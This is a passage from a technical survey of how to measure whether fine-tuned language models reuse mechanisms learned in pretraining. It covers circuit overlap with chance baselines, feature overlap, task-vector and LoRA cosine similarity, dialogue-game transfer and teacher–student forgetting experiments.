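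The amount of fine-tuning probably matters more. For a relation with 100 training subjects, Mehri and Schütze trained for 500 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.00001, while Yang and Park trained for about 33,000 steps with a rate of 0.0002. The models differ too much for these numbers to be directly comparable, but the readout's better performance under the penalty also suggests that the amount of fine-tuning matters.

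The probes also differed in how closely they matched the final test. In the experiment with animal labels, the probe classified unseen subjects from the same groups as the training subjects, as the fine-tuned model did. In the angle experiment, the researchers fitted and scored the readout on problems within one group of cities, while the final test combined the groups. A model with two accurate but badly aligned maps could therefore do well on the readout and fail the test. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because one of the geometric summaries measured whether a readout of city coordinates carried over from one group to the other, and it hardly predicted the test score.

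### Changing the representation

In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average test score rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Scrambled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position, left it at 0.17. When they removed the true coordinates at test time, performance fell to chance or below, so the model depended on them.

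They then used representation distillation to copy representations between models. A poor model continues pretraining with an extra loss, kept on during fine-tuning, that pulls its fifth-layer activations towards those of a good model. This raised the test scores of two poor models from 0.10 and 0.07 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them instead to match the good model's output probabilities gave both a score of 0.07. The two poor models already agreed with the good model on 81% of next tokens, despite a difference that mattered for fine-tuning.

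Models pretrained without any statement linking the two groups of cities never scored above 0.20 in 30 fine-tuning runs. Extra training on statements that linked the groups did not fix this, but representation distillation from a model with a shared map raised one such model from 0.08 to 0.32. In this small setting, fine-tuning could not teach the models a relation between the groups that was missing from pretraining.

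The result also held in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each pretrained with ten different seeds. The models had to combine two facts about invented people, such as the city someone lives in and the country that city is in. Copying a stronger model's activations at layer 10 of 12 raised the weakest 160M model's score from 0.222 to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control that pulled the model towards its own earlier activations. Copying activations at an early layer did not give this advantage.

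### Does generalisation from old knowledge show reuse?

Accuracy on the animal labels is better evidence of reuse than ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning, because a model that beats chance with arbitrary labels and unseen subjects must rely on something learned in pretraining. But the model may not have used the relation the researchers had in mind. It might group Munich with Paris because both names often occur near the same words, without using anything like a "continent" feature. Even if it uses such a feature, it may read it with different components from those that answer the original question.

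The fine-tuned models' mistakes suggest that the models often do not retrieve the original answer before giving the new label. Mehri and Schütze translated each wrong label back into the answer it stood for, so that "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". If the fine-tuned model retrieved the continent as before and then converted it into an animal, its mistakes should resemble the base model's, but they resembled the probe's more. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after randomly shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors. The base model's accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The fine-tuned models may therefore reuse the representation of the subject but not the mechanism that normally turns it into an answer.

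To test this, a researcher could replace the 16 numbers $z$ for Munich with those for Tokyo at the layer where the probe works best, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If both tasks use this part of the activation, the base model should now place Munich in Asia and the fine-tuned model should label it "zebra". Swapping 16 random directions should have much less effect.

If the swap worked, it would confirm that the two tasks share a representation. To show that they also share components, the researcher would need to find the heads and MLP blocks that write the continent information into Munich's activation in the base model, then run the same disabling and patching tests on them as for arithmetic in Goat-7B. Blocking the heads that carry "Europe" to the end of the original question would show whether the fine-tuned model still depends on the old answer. If the model still produces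 the animal labels, fine-tuning has connected an old representation to a new output.

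## Overlap of the components and features two tasks use

Circuit overlap measures how many of the same components a base model uses for two tasks. The method is to find the circuit for each task, by activation patching or a faster estimate of it, and count the components that appear in both. A probe can show that the model holds the information a new task needs, but not which components supply it. If arithmetic and box tracking used many of the same heads in LLaMA-7B, arithmetic training would have existing heads to reuse. Of all the relatedness scores, circuit overlap comes closest to measuring reuse. But the same component can do different things in two tasks, and some components appear in the circuit of nearly every task.

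### The Jaccard index and its chance level

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no components in common. Suppose a network has 100 components and each circuit contains 10. If the circuits share six components, they contain 14 different ones between them, and the index is $6/14 \approx 0.43$. Two random sets of 10 would share one component on average, for an index of about $1/19 \approx 0.05$. They would share six or more only about once in 31,000 draws.

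The chance level rises quickly with circuit size. Two random sets that each contain a fraction $k$ of the network have an index of about $k/(2-k)$, which is 0.05 when each set contains a tenth of the network and 0.33 when each contains half. An index of 0.33 would therefore be far above chance for small circuits but uninformative for circuits as large as the 297-head one that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found in Qwen.

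This calculation assumes that a search is equally likely to pick any component, but searches pick MLP blocks more often than heads. In Li and Subramani's experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% of components for an average addition prompt contained 42 heads and all 28 MLP blocks. The top 10% for a task about people's names contained 48 heads and 22 MLP blocks. Two random sets of 70 from the model's 700 components would share 7 on average, an index of 0.05. Random sets with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as these two tasks' sets would share about 25, an index of 0.22.

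### Two tasks with mostly the same heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found an early case of high overlap between the components GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a text that names two people, one of them twice, and must complete a phrase such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the other name. In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one.

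Merullo and colleagues used path patching on the attention heads and kept the most important 2%. Together, the two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of those were in both, so the Jaccard index is 0.78. Random sets of the same sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two heads, giving an index of 0.04.

The common heads also behaved similarly in the two tasks. Some detected a repeated word, and "mover" heads copied a word from the prompt into the answer. The circuits differed in how the mover heads found the right word. In IOI, three inhibition heads steered them away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head lowered that name's score. In Colored Objects, three other heads steered them towards the object in the question, but not reliably. The model always answered with one of the three colours in the prompt, but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

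To test whether the mover heads would also respond to inhibition in Colored Objects, Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. This rise doesn't show that the model could have solved the task alone, because the intervention relied on the researchers knowing which colours were wrong. Better evidence is that the mover heads, which the researchers did not alter, attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts.

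The four heads in this experiment are the four that appeared only in the IOI circuit, so they counted as a difference between the tasks in the overlap score. But in both tasks, these heads were active and the mover heads responded to them. Fine-tuning on Colored Objects might only need to give these heads a better signal, and an overlap score from the base model would not show that possibility.

Merullo and colleagues also examined two tasks that they expected to be different. The greater-than circuit had 18 components and the circuit for naming capital cities had 16, and each shared 4 with the Colored Objects circuit. Both circuits included MLP blocks, which could not overlap because the searches for the first two tasks covered only heads. Counting only heads, the overlap is 4 of 9 for greater-than and 4 of 7 for capitals, while chance would give less than one shared head in each case. Overlap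 among heads was therefore substantial even for tasks that look unrelated.

### Unrelated tasks and the choice of method

Li and Subramani tested how common such overlap is, using six tasks and five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, a multiple-choice quiz about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

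They then set a circuit's activations to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new prompts. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they remove task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much harm as removing the task's own circuit. Li and Subramani repeated everything with neurons as the unit, and with two ways of scoring components: EAP-IG, which Wang and colleagues used in their study of mathematical fine-tuning, and relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with the result of a modified backward pass.

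| Unit and scoring method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Specificity gap, activations set to zero (points) | Specificity gap, activations set to their average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

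Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their task. Removing a neuron circuit harmed its own task much more than other tasks, but few neurons recurred across a task's prompts. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark. A score based on neurons might therefore detect little beyond near-duplicate tasks.

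The choice of scoring method affected overlap more than the choice of task. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks averaged 0.56. Overlap scores that mix methods are therefore unreliable. If one team finds the box-tracking circuit with path patching and another finds the arithmetic circuit with EAP-IG, a low index may reflect only the difference in methods.

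MLP blocks account for much of the overlap under EAP-IG. In the two Gemma 2 models, the circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani report overlaps between tasks of 83% and 88%. Each of these models has only 26 MLP blocks, so two random choices of 24 blocks would overlap by about 86%. The small number of blocks also weakens one of the study's controls, which removes random components of the same types from outside the circuit. With 24 of the 26 blocks in the circuit, too few remain for a matched comparison.

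Removing the components that two tasks shared did the most harm in every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit mainly harmed addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the start-of-text token.

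These results don't overturn Merullo and colleagues' conclusion, which also rests on tests of what the heads do. But an index of 0.78 alone would not have shown that the two tasks share an algorithm. Larger models may behave differently, since they have more room for separate circuits.

### Overlap and damage after fine-tuning

The experiments above compare circuits within one unchanged model. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether overlap is associated with transfer after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation.

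In each fine-tuned model, they scored the edges by edge attribution patching and kept the top 400. As a check, they replaced these edges' activations with corrupted ones, which lowered performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges lowered it by 44% to 67%, so the selected edges mattered more, but corrupting random edges also did substantial damage.

They also measured how far each head's attention weights had moved from the base model's and averaged the result over each layer. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. This is another reason not to infer where a mechanism is from how much the attention changed, though averaging over a layer can hide a large change in one important head.

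To study transfer, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one task and tested it on a task of another kind, such as training on sentiment and testing on translation, for 24 pairs per model. Their overlap score appears to be the share of the 400 edges that two tasks have in common, since nearly all the values are multiples of 0.25%. Fine-tuning generally made the model worse at the second task, and they report that pairs with more overlap tended to get worse by more, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2 Small.

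The published results for individual pairs support this in only two of the four models. If every change for these 24 pairs is treated as a drop (their table does not mark the direction), the rank correlation between overlap and damage is 0.61 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.44 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.02 for GPT-2 Small and −0.21 for Llama-2-7B. In Llama-3.2-1B, the eight largest drops are in the eight pairs where the model had trained on sentiment. A model that has learned to answer with a single label may fail at translation because of the answer format, regardless of which edges the tasks share.

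Overlap did not distinguish helpful sources from harmful ones either. Training Llama-2-7B on film-review sentiment (SST-2) improved its score on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) by 89.2%, with an overlap of 8%. Training it on question answering (SQuAD) changed the same score by 2.2%, with an overlap of 46.75%. Ranking sources by overlap would have put SQuAD far ahead of SST-2.

To test whether the common components caused the damage, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the remaining weights on the first task. In nine experiments on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is compatible with their explanation that training adapts the common components to the first task in ways that hurt the second.

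But freezing any large part of a network limits how much it can change, which tends to reduce forgetting. Li and colleagues did not freeze an equal number of other components for comparison. If the common set included most of the MLP blocks, as the circuits in Li and Subramani's models often did, freezing it would have fixed a large share of all the weights.

They also do not report how well the models learned the first task with those components frozen, which would be the most informative score for predicting reuse. If a model learned the task just as well, the frozen components would have been good enough in their original form, and further tests could show whether the model was using them. If it learned the task poorly, the gain on the second task might only show that the model had trained less. Li and colleagues' overlap score also could not have predicted reuse in advance, because they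 took the circuits from models that were already fine-tuned.

### Features that two tasks use differently

Researchers can also compare tasks by the features they activate, but a list of active features leaves out how each one affects the answer. In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse-autoencoder features associated with how useful a prompt's worked examples are. For each of 64 inputs per dataset, they tried 32 sets of examples and measured how much each set improved the model's prediction of the correct answer.

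They then compared pairs of sets for the same input. If $\Delta U$ is the difference in usefulness between two sets and $\Delta A_j$ is the difference in the activation of feature $j$, the feature's score is approximately

$$S_j = \frac{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum \Delta U \, \Delta A_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta A_j)}}$$

where the sum covers all $n$ pairs. A positive score means that the feature tends to be more active in prompts with useful examples. A negative score means the reverse. In Gemma 2 2B, Hao and colleagues kept the 512 most positive and 512 most negative of 16,384 features for each dataset.

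The four classification datasets covered news topics, restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and emotions in conversations. Their selected features overlapped little, and the shared features had scores of mixed sign. A feature's sign doesn't necessarily match the sentiment of the text it responds to. For example, the top feature for laptop reviews responded to phrases such as "works great" but had a negative score, perhaps because such phrases don't mention the aspect of the laptop that the question is about.

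A difference in sign is informative only if the overlap exceeds chance. Two random selections of 1,024 features would share 64, and about half of those would have opposite signs if signs were random too. When the overlap is large, opposite signs could mean that both tasks use a feature but require it to have opposite effects on the output. Fine-tuning on one task would then probably harm the other, even though the Jaccard index counts the feature as shared.

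A signed score would account for features that help one task but hurt the other. One such score is the cosine of $e_A$ and $e_B$, where $e_A$ lists each feature's effect on task $A$, meaning how much the correct answer's score falls when the feature is removed. If two features have effects of 2 and 1 on one task and −2 and 1 on the other, the Jaccard index is 1 because the tasks use the same features, but the cosine is $(-4+1)/5 = -0.6$.

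PULSE does not measure causal effects, because its scores record only an association between activation and usefulness. With four worked examples per prompt, choosing the examples with PULSE's selected features gave an average accuracy of 73.5%, only slightly better than the 72.1% from randomly selected features. In a version that also used the ordinary similarity of all features, features selected on one dataset worked almost as well on another (76.1%, against 77.3% with the dataset's own features). Given how well random features did, this does not show that the datasets rely on the same features. Hao and colleagues also did no fine-tuning.

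The features that recur across a task's prompts can differ from the ones that matter causally. Li and Subramani repeated their circuit search with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. On IOI, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts, but removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which reduced its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

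Two tasks with the same template could therefore look closely related because they activate the same features. Suppose each task activates 25 features, 20 of them in common, for a Jaccard index of $20/30 \approx 0.67$. If removing features shows that only five matter for each task, and one of these matters for both, the index for the features that matter is $1/9 \approx 0.11$. The second number is more relevant to reuse, but computing it requires intervening on every feature or estimating the effects of those interventions well.

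### Controls for an overlap score

Researchers should calculate how much overlap to expect by chance before interpreting the overlap they measure. Li and colleagues compared each task's heads with the model's induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it. The highest overlap they found was 16.7%, for question answering in GPT-2 Small, and they suggest that this task may draw on induction heads more than the others do. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, of which 24 were induction heads and 109 were in the task's circuit. These two sets shared 19 heads, but random sets of the same sizes would share about 18.

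Random sets are still too weak a comparison, because searches favour certain components on every task. A stricter baseline is the average overlap with unrelated tasks, $\bar J(A, U)$. Noise between searches also keeps the highest overlap one can expect below 1. If $A'$ is the result of a second search for $A$ on fresh prompts, one way to combine the two corrections is

$$J^*(A, B) = \frac{J(A, B) - \bar J(A, U)}{J(A, A') - \bar J(A, U)}$$

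Suppose two searches for the box-tracking circuit overlap by 0.80, the circuit overlaps with unrelated tasks by 0.56 on average, and it overlaps with the arithmetic circuit by 0.62. The corrected score is $0.06/0.24 = 0.25$, much lower than the raw overlap of 0.62. If two searches for the same task overlap only as much as searches for unrelated tasks, the denominator is zero and we can't learn anything specific to that task from the circuits. All the searches have to use the same method, unit and circuit size.

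Researchers must also compute the score on the base model, before fine-tuning, which limits it to tasks the model can already do to some extent. To test what the components that remain after the corrections do, they can swap activations between prompts, as Prakash and colleagues did, and record whether each component helps or hurts each task.

Even a well-controlled overlap score has to be compared with reuse after fine-tuning to show whether it predicts reuse. This comparison requires many pairs of tasks and, for each pair, a measurement of how much the fine-tuned model's performance on the new task depends on the old components. Researchers can first run this test in small teacher–student networks, where they choose how related two tasks are. In language models, the comparison should include scores that need less compute, such as base-model accuracy or a linear readout, because searching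 for circuits is worth the extra compute only if it predicts reuse better than these scores do.

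## Cosine similarity of task vectors

Circuit overlap compares the components that two tasks use in the base model. Another approach is to fine-tune the base model separately on each task and compare how the weights changed. If $\Phi_0$ stands for the base weights and $\Phi_t$ for the weights after fine-tuning on task $t$, the score for two tasks is the cosine similarity of their task vectors,

$$\tau_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_0$$

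The cosine depends on the direction of the changes. Suppose training changes three weights by $(2, 1, 0)$ on one task and by $(1, -2, 0)$ on another. Both tasks change the same two weights, but the cosine is 0.

After one step of plain gradient descent, each task vector is the task's gradient multiplied by $-\eta$, so the cosine equals the gradient similarity at the base weights. After more steps, the two can differ because later gradients depend on earlier steps.

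Computing the cosine requires fine-tuning on both tasks, and by then a researcher could test each fine-tuned model on the other task directly. The cosine is therefore mainly useful for grouping tasks or explaining transfer that has already been measured.

### Nearly orthogonal task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on eight image classification tasks. Subtracting a task's vector from the base weights lowered the largest model's accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer lowered average task accuracy only to 60.9%, so the vector's direction matters. Adding the vectors of two tasks gave a single model with, on average,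 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" suggests that adding task vectors works because the vectors of different tasks are mostly close to orthogonal. The main exceptions were two groups of similar tasks. One group was handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits, and the other was two satellite image datasets. These exceptions suggest that the cosine reflects relatedness, but the satellite tasks also have similar images, which could align the updates even if the model needed different skills.

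Ilharco and colleagues also found that a task vector reaches nearly its final direction early in fine-tuning. After a few hundred of the 2,000 steps, adding the intermediate vector to the base weights worked almost as well as adding the final one. A researcher who already has finished source vectors might therefore need only a short run on a new target task to estimate the new vector's cosine similarity with them.

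The cosines also depend on the fine-tuning method. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Efficient Multi-Task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization*, compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and a linearised version of LoRA. In the linearised version, the model's output depends on the trainable weights $\phi$ only through a first-order approximation around their starting values:

$$f(x; \phi) \approx f(x; \phi_0) + \nabla_\phi f(x; \phi_0)^\top (\phi - \phi_0)$$

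For both CLIP and the language model Flan-T5, task vectors from full fine-tuning were closer to orthogonal than those from LoRA. Vectors from linearised LoRA were also closer to orthogonal than those from ordinary LoRA. Each comparison used the same tasks and base model, so the differences came from the fine-tuning method, and a cosine of 0.1 under one method can't be compared with 0.1 under another.

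### What counts as a high cosine

Two runs on the same task produce different task vectors, so the highest cosine one can expect between related tasks is well below 1. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, measured this for seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data, with three LoRA runs per model on each of the eight tasks Ilharco and colleagues used. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, then compared pairs of runs under three conditions.

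| Base model | Task | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same, different seed | 0.424 |
| Same | Different | 0.014 |
| Different | Same | 0.0002 |

A cosine of 0.2 between two tasks would be nearly half the 0.424 found between repeated runs of one task, although it looks low on a scale from −1 to 1. The 0.424 applies only to rank-16 LoRA on these image models, so other models and training methods need their own repeated runs.

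The near-zero cosines between base models do not show that the models solve the tasks differently. An attention head compares a query vector $q$ with key vectors $k$ by their dot products. If $R$ is a rotation, then

$$(Rq)^\top (Rk) = q^\top k$$

so rotating all of a head's queries and keys leaves its attention unchanged. Two models can compute exactly the same function with differently rotated heads, and fine-tuning on the same task can then move their weights in nearly orthogonal directions. Kawamoto and colleagues prove a version of this for rotations that only reorder coordinates and flip signs. If these are random and independent, and every head changes by the same amount, the typical cosine for their CLIP models is at most 0.0074. Two models with identical mechanisms could therefore score almost 0.

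Watanabe and colleagues also trained one LoRA update on all seven models together. It averaged 89.3% accuracy across the models, compared with 90.3% for the separate updates. A single update could therefore work for all seven models, even though the separately trained updates had very low cosine similarity to one another. They warn that a low cosine alone does not show that two updates are functionally independent.

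### Comparing LoRA updates

As with Fisher embeddings, comparing LoRA's matrices $B$ and $A$ separately can mislead, because for any invertible matrix $C$

$$BA = (BC)(C^{-1}A)$$

so many pairs of matrices give the same update. If one run ends with $B$ and $A$ and another with $-B$ and $-A$, both models are identical. The cosine of the products is 1, but the cosine of the matrices themselves, with their entries strung together, is −1.

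Tang and colleagues compared the changes in the LoRA matrices, not in their products. They argue that the comparison with full fine-tuning is fair because the two methods update different subsets of one larger set of weights. Even so, different LoRA matrices can give the same update, so some of the difference they found between LoRA and full fine-tuning may come from comparing the matrices instead of their products.

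Comparing products takes little extra compute. The inner product of two updates is

$$\langle B_1A_1, B_2A_2 \rangle = \mathrm{tr}\left[(B_1^\top B_2)(A_2 A_1^\top)\right]$$

Both bracketed matrices are $r \times r$, so a researcher never has to compute the full updates. If the adapters use LoRA's usual scaling factors, these multiply the result.

*Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* proposes another measure for LoRA updates, which compares the directions in which they can change a layer's output. If the columns of $U_i$ are an orthonormal basis for the column space of $B_iA_i$, the similarity is

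$$\mathrm{sim}(i, j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,\lVert U_i^\top U_j \rVert_F$$

The subspace overlap is 1 if the two updates write to the same $r$-dimensional space and 0 if their spaces are orthogonal. Two random spaces have an overlap of about $\sqrt{r/d}$ in a layer with $d$ outputs, which is 0.1 for $r = 16$ and $d = 1{,}600$. The overlap doesn't depend on the sign or size of the changes, so an update and its opposite score 1.

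In a test with six simple tasks, cosine similarity grouped the tasks roughly as a person would. Counting the letters in a list had high similarity to counting the numbers in it, and two arithmetic tasks on lists were also similar to each other. Similarity also tracked the benefit of joint training. With 50 examples per task, the model improved more at removing even numbers from a list when it trained jointly on similar tasks. When the tasks were very dissimilar, training on each alone worked better. This is evidence about gains from joint training, but the experiment did not test which components the tasks share.

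### Fifteen roles in nine dialogue games

*Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) compares the similarity of weight updates with measured transfer. It uses clembench, a collection of games that language models play by exchanging messages. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using forbidden words and the other guesses it. In the image game, one player describes a grid of characters and the other tries to redraw it. Treating each role as a separate task gives 15 tasks from nine games.

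Momentè and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 585 transcripts of successful play per task. They tested each of the 15 fine-tuned models on every task, with a larger Qwen model playing the other role in two-player games. The transfer matrix records the change in a quality score, which measures how well a model plays separately from whether it follows the rules. They removed the negative entries and, as in Taskonomy, used the rest to choose which tasks to train on under a limited budget.

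The best source of training for a game was sometimes a different game. Training on answering yes-or-no questions in one guessing game raised the score for guessing words in Codenames by 50 points, while training on the Codenames role itself raised it by 22. Spatial games, such as the image game, were the most useful sources overall. The chosen plans scored much higher than 1,000 random ones, but this isn't strong evidence for them because the optimiser chose them to maximise the same score.

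Some of the gains probably have little to do with skill. All 15 sources raised the score for answering yes-or-no questions by 77 to 90 points. Since scores run from 0 to 100, the base model must have scored 10 or less, and training on any game closed most of the gap to 100. The model may only have learned the expected form of reply.

For the weight comparison, Momentè and colleagues calculated the cosine of the task vectors and a second measure called subspace overlap. For each weight matrix in the MLP blocks, they took the five input directions to which the update responds most strongly (its top right singular vectors) as the columns of $V_A$ and $V_B$, and computed

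$$\mathrm{ovl}(A, B) = \frac{1}{5}\,\lVert V_A^\top V_B \rVert_F^2$$

The average overlap was 0.406 for two roles in the same game and 0.239 for roles in different games. The same-game average was higher in all 96 weight matrices. The table gives the results for four pairs of tasks, with transfer in points.

| Task A | Task B | Cosine | Overlap | Change on B after training on A | Change on A after training on B |
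|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image game, describer | Match-it (do two players have the same grid?) | 0.129 | 0.447 | +10.0 | +6.9 |
| Taboo, clue giver | Taboo, guesser | 0.074 | 0.357 | −13.3 | −12.5 |
| Image game, describer | Reference game, describer | 0.023 | 0.165 | +20.0 | −12.9 |
| Image game, describer | Reference game, guesser | 0.020 | 0.127 | 0.0 | +3.7 |

The first two pairs have the most similar updates, but the tasks help each other in one pair and harm each other in the other. The third pair has a low cosine, yet it shows the largest gain in one direction and negative transfer in the other. A symmetric score can't reflect this difference between directions.

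Momentè and colleagues conclude that similarity between task vectors reflects the game and the player's role, not transfer. The conclusion is plausible, but they compare similarity with transfer for only a few pairs and report no correlation over all of them. They tested on 20 held-out games per task and report no repeated runs, so two games could account for a 10-point change. They also give conflicting transfer values for one pair, +20 in the matrix and −15 in the comparison with similarity. The evidence that roles in the same game have similar updates is much stronger, though the transcripts of the two roles also share much of their text.

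### Two updates that read the same feature

A small example shows how a cosine of 0 can hide reuse. Suppose fine-tuning on two tasks changes the same weight matrix by

$$\Delta_1 = u_1 v^\top, \qquad \Delta_2 = u_2 v^\top$$

For an input $x$, the first update adds $(v \cdot x)\,u_1$ to the layer's output, and the second adds $(v \cdot x)\,u_2$. The vector $v$ determines which property of the input the update responds to, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ determine what it writes. The inner product of the two updates is

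$$\langle \Delta_1, \Delta_2 \rangle = \mathrm{tr}(v\,u_1^\top u_2\,v^\top) = (u_1 \cdot u_2)(v \cdot v)$$

If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal, the cosine is 0, although both updates read the same feature $v$.

For example, let $v = (1, 1)$, $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0, 1)$. For $x = (2, 1)$, the first update adds $(3, 0)$ and the second adds $(0, 3)$. For $x = (1, -1)$, neither adds anything.

For example, suppose a direction in LLaMA-7B's residual stream represents "the correct object is third in the list". One fine-tuning task could require the answer "third", and another the answer "3". Both would use the position that the base model already computes, but they would push the output towards different tokens.

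More generally, if the updates read from different directions $v_1$ and $v_2$,

$$\cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) = \cos(u_1, u_2)\,\cos(v_1, v_2)$$

A cosine of 0.1 can therefore come from two updates that read the same feature but write in nearly unrelated directions, or from two that write in the same direction but read nearly unrelated features. Comparing the input and output sides separately would distinguish these cases. In the example, the column-space similarity proposed for LoRA is 0, while the input-side overlap from the dialogue-games study is 1.

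However, as with circuits, overlap with unrelated tasks is a fairer baseline for input-side overlap than the value for random directions. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of terms $e\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the activation entering the layer and $e$ is the error at its output. Updates therefore tend to read whatever directions are strong in the activations, including directions active on nearly all text. This may explain why the overlap between different games was about 160 times the value for random directions (0.0015).

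With LoRA, the input directions are even harder to interpret, because $A$ tends to stay close to its random starting value. Two runs that start from the same $A$ would have similar input directions regardless of their tasks.

### Mechanisms that fine-tuning leaves alone

A cosine of 1 does not show reuse either, because, as with aligned gradients, both runs could be building the same new mechanism.

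Task vectors subtract the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$, so they also leave out every component that fine-tuning does not change. In the example with "third" and "3", both tasks depend on the attention heads that find the object's position. If neither run changes those heads, their entries in both task vectors are zero. The cosine then measures only how similar the changes to other weights are and misses the mechanism that both tasks reuse.

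To check for a common feature, a researcher could remove the direction $v$ from the activations that enter the layer,

$$x \leftarrow x - \frac{v \cdot x}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

in the base model and in both fine-tuned models. If box tracking fails in the base model and both new tasks fail in their own models, while removing a random direction does little harm, all three depend on $v$. Copying the base model's head outputs into each fine-tuned model would then show whether the original heads can still supply it.

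## Experiments that set relatedness and measure what is reused

With natural tasks like box tracking and arithmetic, nobody knows exactly how related two tasks are, and the evidence of reuse is usually partial. Researchers can avoid both problems with small artificial networks by choosing how related two tasks are, training a network on one and then the other, and observing which hidden units it uses.

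### Two teachers and one student

Earlier experiments on image networks had found that forgetting was worst when the old and new tasks were moderately similar, not when they were very different. To explain this, Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a teacher–student setup. A teacher is a small network with fixed random weights. Its output on any input counts as the correct answer, so each teacher defines a task. The student is another network that learns to reproduce those answers. All the networks have the form

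$$\phi(x) = \sum_l v_l\, g\!\left(\frac{w_l \cdot x}{\sqrt D}\right)$$

where $x$ is a list of $D$ random numbers, $w_l$ holds the weights into hidden unit $l$, $v_l$ is the weight out of it, and $g$ is an S-shaped function. In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student has enough units to learn both tasks perfectly. If the teachers' input weights are $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$, the similarity of the tasks is

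$$V = \frac{1}{D}\, w^{(1)} \cdot w^{(2)}$$

The tasks are identical at $V = 1$ and unrelated at $V = 0$. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train the student on the first teacher's answers.
2. Switch to the second teacher. The student keeps its hidden units but gets new output weights for the second task, while its old output weights stay fixed.
3. Keep measuring the error on the first teacher. Forgetting is the rise in this error since the switch.
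4. Track the size of each student unit and its overlap with each teacher's unit, calculated in the same way as $V$.

The last step makes reuse visible. After the first phase, one student unit matched the first teacher almost exactly and the other was nearly inactive. The outcome of the next phase depended on $V$.

| Similarity | Unit that learned the first task | Spare unit | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
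| $V = 0$ | Moves slightly, then returns | Learns the second teacher | Low |
| Intermediate | Turns part of the way to the second teacher | Makes up the difference | Highest |
| $V = 1$ | Moves briefly, then returns and does both tasks | Stays mostly inactive | Low |

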